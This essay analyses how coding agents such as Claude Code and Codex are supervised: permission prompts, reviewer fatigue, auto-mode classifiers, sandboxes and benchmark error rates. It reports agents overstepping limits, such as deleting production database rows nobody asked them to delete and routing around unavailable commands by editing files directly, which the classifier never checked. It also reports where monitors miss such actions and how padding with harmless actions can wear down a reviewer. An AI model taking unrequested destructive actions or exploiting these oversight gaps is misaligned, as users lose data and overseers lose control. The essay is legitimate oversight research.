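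A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve out of habit. If almost all commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve almost all of them. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an "Auto-review" mode in which a second agent reviews requests for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this second agent approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal use. Boredom can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is software. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

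Many people avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python" in advance, which lets an agent do almost anything.

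*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user's settings approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

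Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covered millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

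The rise may come from more chances to interrupt rather than closer supervision, because a turn without approval stops can contain more actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), and most interruptions were not about safety.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's strongest evidence that people miss dangerous actions comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the experiment and didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Anthropic also ran the auto-mode classifier on the same commands. The following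 breakdown is based on its published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester check every command in addition to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they rarely caught the classifier's mistakes.

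Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who worked fastest and read least, some of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, still lists the decline as a hypothesis to test. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

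The experiment did not measure how often testers blocked harmless commands, so an overseer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers also had little to lose, because the code and data weren't theirs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if people read more carefully when they expect danger.

An independent experiment supports that idea. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven, slightly more than the 54% in a group with automated review. These people saw only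 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones. Neither result therefore gives a general detection rate for people.

### When more review catches less

If attention runs out, an overseer that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

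*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting tired. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

In the simulation, an automated guard scores the risk of 125 actions and sends the riskiest to the reviewer. Dangerous actions get through if the guard allows them or if the tired reviewer approves them.

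| Requests before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. Still, the model offers a way to estimate the time lost when requests use up a reviewer's attention. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each further request lowers the chance of catching a later dangerous action by two percentage points. If one such action is still to come and missing it would waste 100 minutes, a needless request wastes an expected 2 minutes, plus the seconds it takes to answer.

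An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attacker who adds 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. When the guard sends 26%, the attack never succeeds until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

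These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. That also depends on how often each mode is flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be both flagged and seriously harmful.

Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is the better safeguard.

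The output figures have the same weakness. Among companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, adopters of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). People who write a lot of code have more reason to adopt it, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Reviewing pull requests also takes attention, so some of the checking has only moved to a later stage.

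Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This saves people's attention, but removing most of the prompts was bound to produce a large increase, and the figure doesn't show whether the agent used the extra time well.

Gusto found an auto-mode block in about 10% of its session transcripts, and both Anthropic posts present this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False blocks alone could produce that figure, because at Anthropic's earlier false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

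Anthropic first announced auto mode for only some plans. By 12 November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why tests of the same classifier disagree

Anthropic's earlier error rates for auto mode, 0.4% false blocks and 17% missed overreach, look incompatible with the results of the first independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind the overall rates. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of three agents.

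| Test of Claude Code | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 19.8% of 111 | 81.0% of 142 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier saw | 31.9% of 69 | 70.3% of 91 |
| Yang and colleagues | 37% of 52 | 54% of 24 |

The gap exists partly because auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. It automatically allows file edits inside the project, because developers can review and reverse them. In the test by Ji and colleagues, agents often edited files directly when the expected command was unavailable. These edits account for 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses.

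The larger reason is that the tests used different kinds of requests. Anthropic's harmless calls came from ordinary work, and its dangerous ones were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so a person had recognised each dangerous action as overreach. The independent tests used requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear. Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 32% of the authorised ones and 30% of the unauthorised ones, so it could not distinguish between them.

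Yang and colleagues found that 132 of 143 unauthorised actions by three agents broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark counts only the user's own files as authorised, but the request doesn't mention this. When the researchers added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, both kinds of error fell.

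| Agent | Misses without and with the rules | False blocks without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing rules. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

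Some errors did come from poor judgement. In one run, even with the rules, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it assessed the possible damage as small or reversible.

The two sets of figures can therefore both be right, and a user's error rates will depend on how often their requests are vague. If 1% of a user's harmless actions resembled those in the first independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, the false-block rate would be about 0.7%, nearly double Anthropic's figure.

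Vague requests can also bring back approval prompts, because auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false blocks are independent and occur at a rate of 0.4%, a user would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. At a rate of 37%, a user would get three false blocks in a row after about 30 harmless actions on average.

### How Codex avoids most requests

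Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a project and run local commands without permission. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven, after which the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

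Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. If each request takes 10 seconds to answer, users would have spent two hours answering them instead of half a minute. The sandbox saves even more work than the automated reviewer, because without it all 10,000 actions would need a check.

The safety figures also come from OpenAI itself. It reported that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but a later version missed 93% of the unauthorised actions in the test by Yang and colleagues. In that test too, the requests left out most of the rules that made the actions unauthorised. OpenAI's breakdown doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct.

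### Asking before the work starts

Users usually know the limits their requests leave out, so asking them once about the task may be better than asking about every command. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and had the three agents repeat the tasks from the beginning, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise suggests that agents should confirm the goal and its limits before they start. People rejected 39% of plans, which suggests they are willing to object at that stage.

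However, the rules in this experiment came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to supply their own, and Yan found that this can go badly. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

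Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was at work. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower. The share of unrequested actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action individually. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules.
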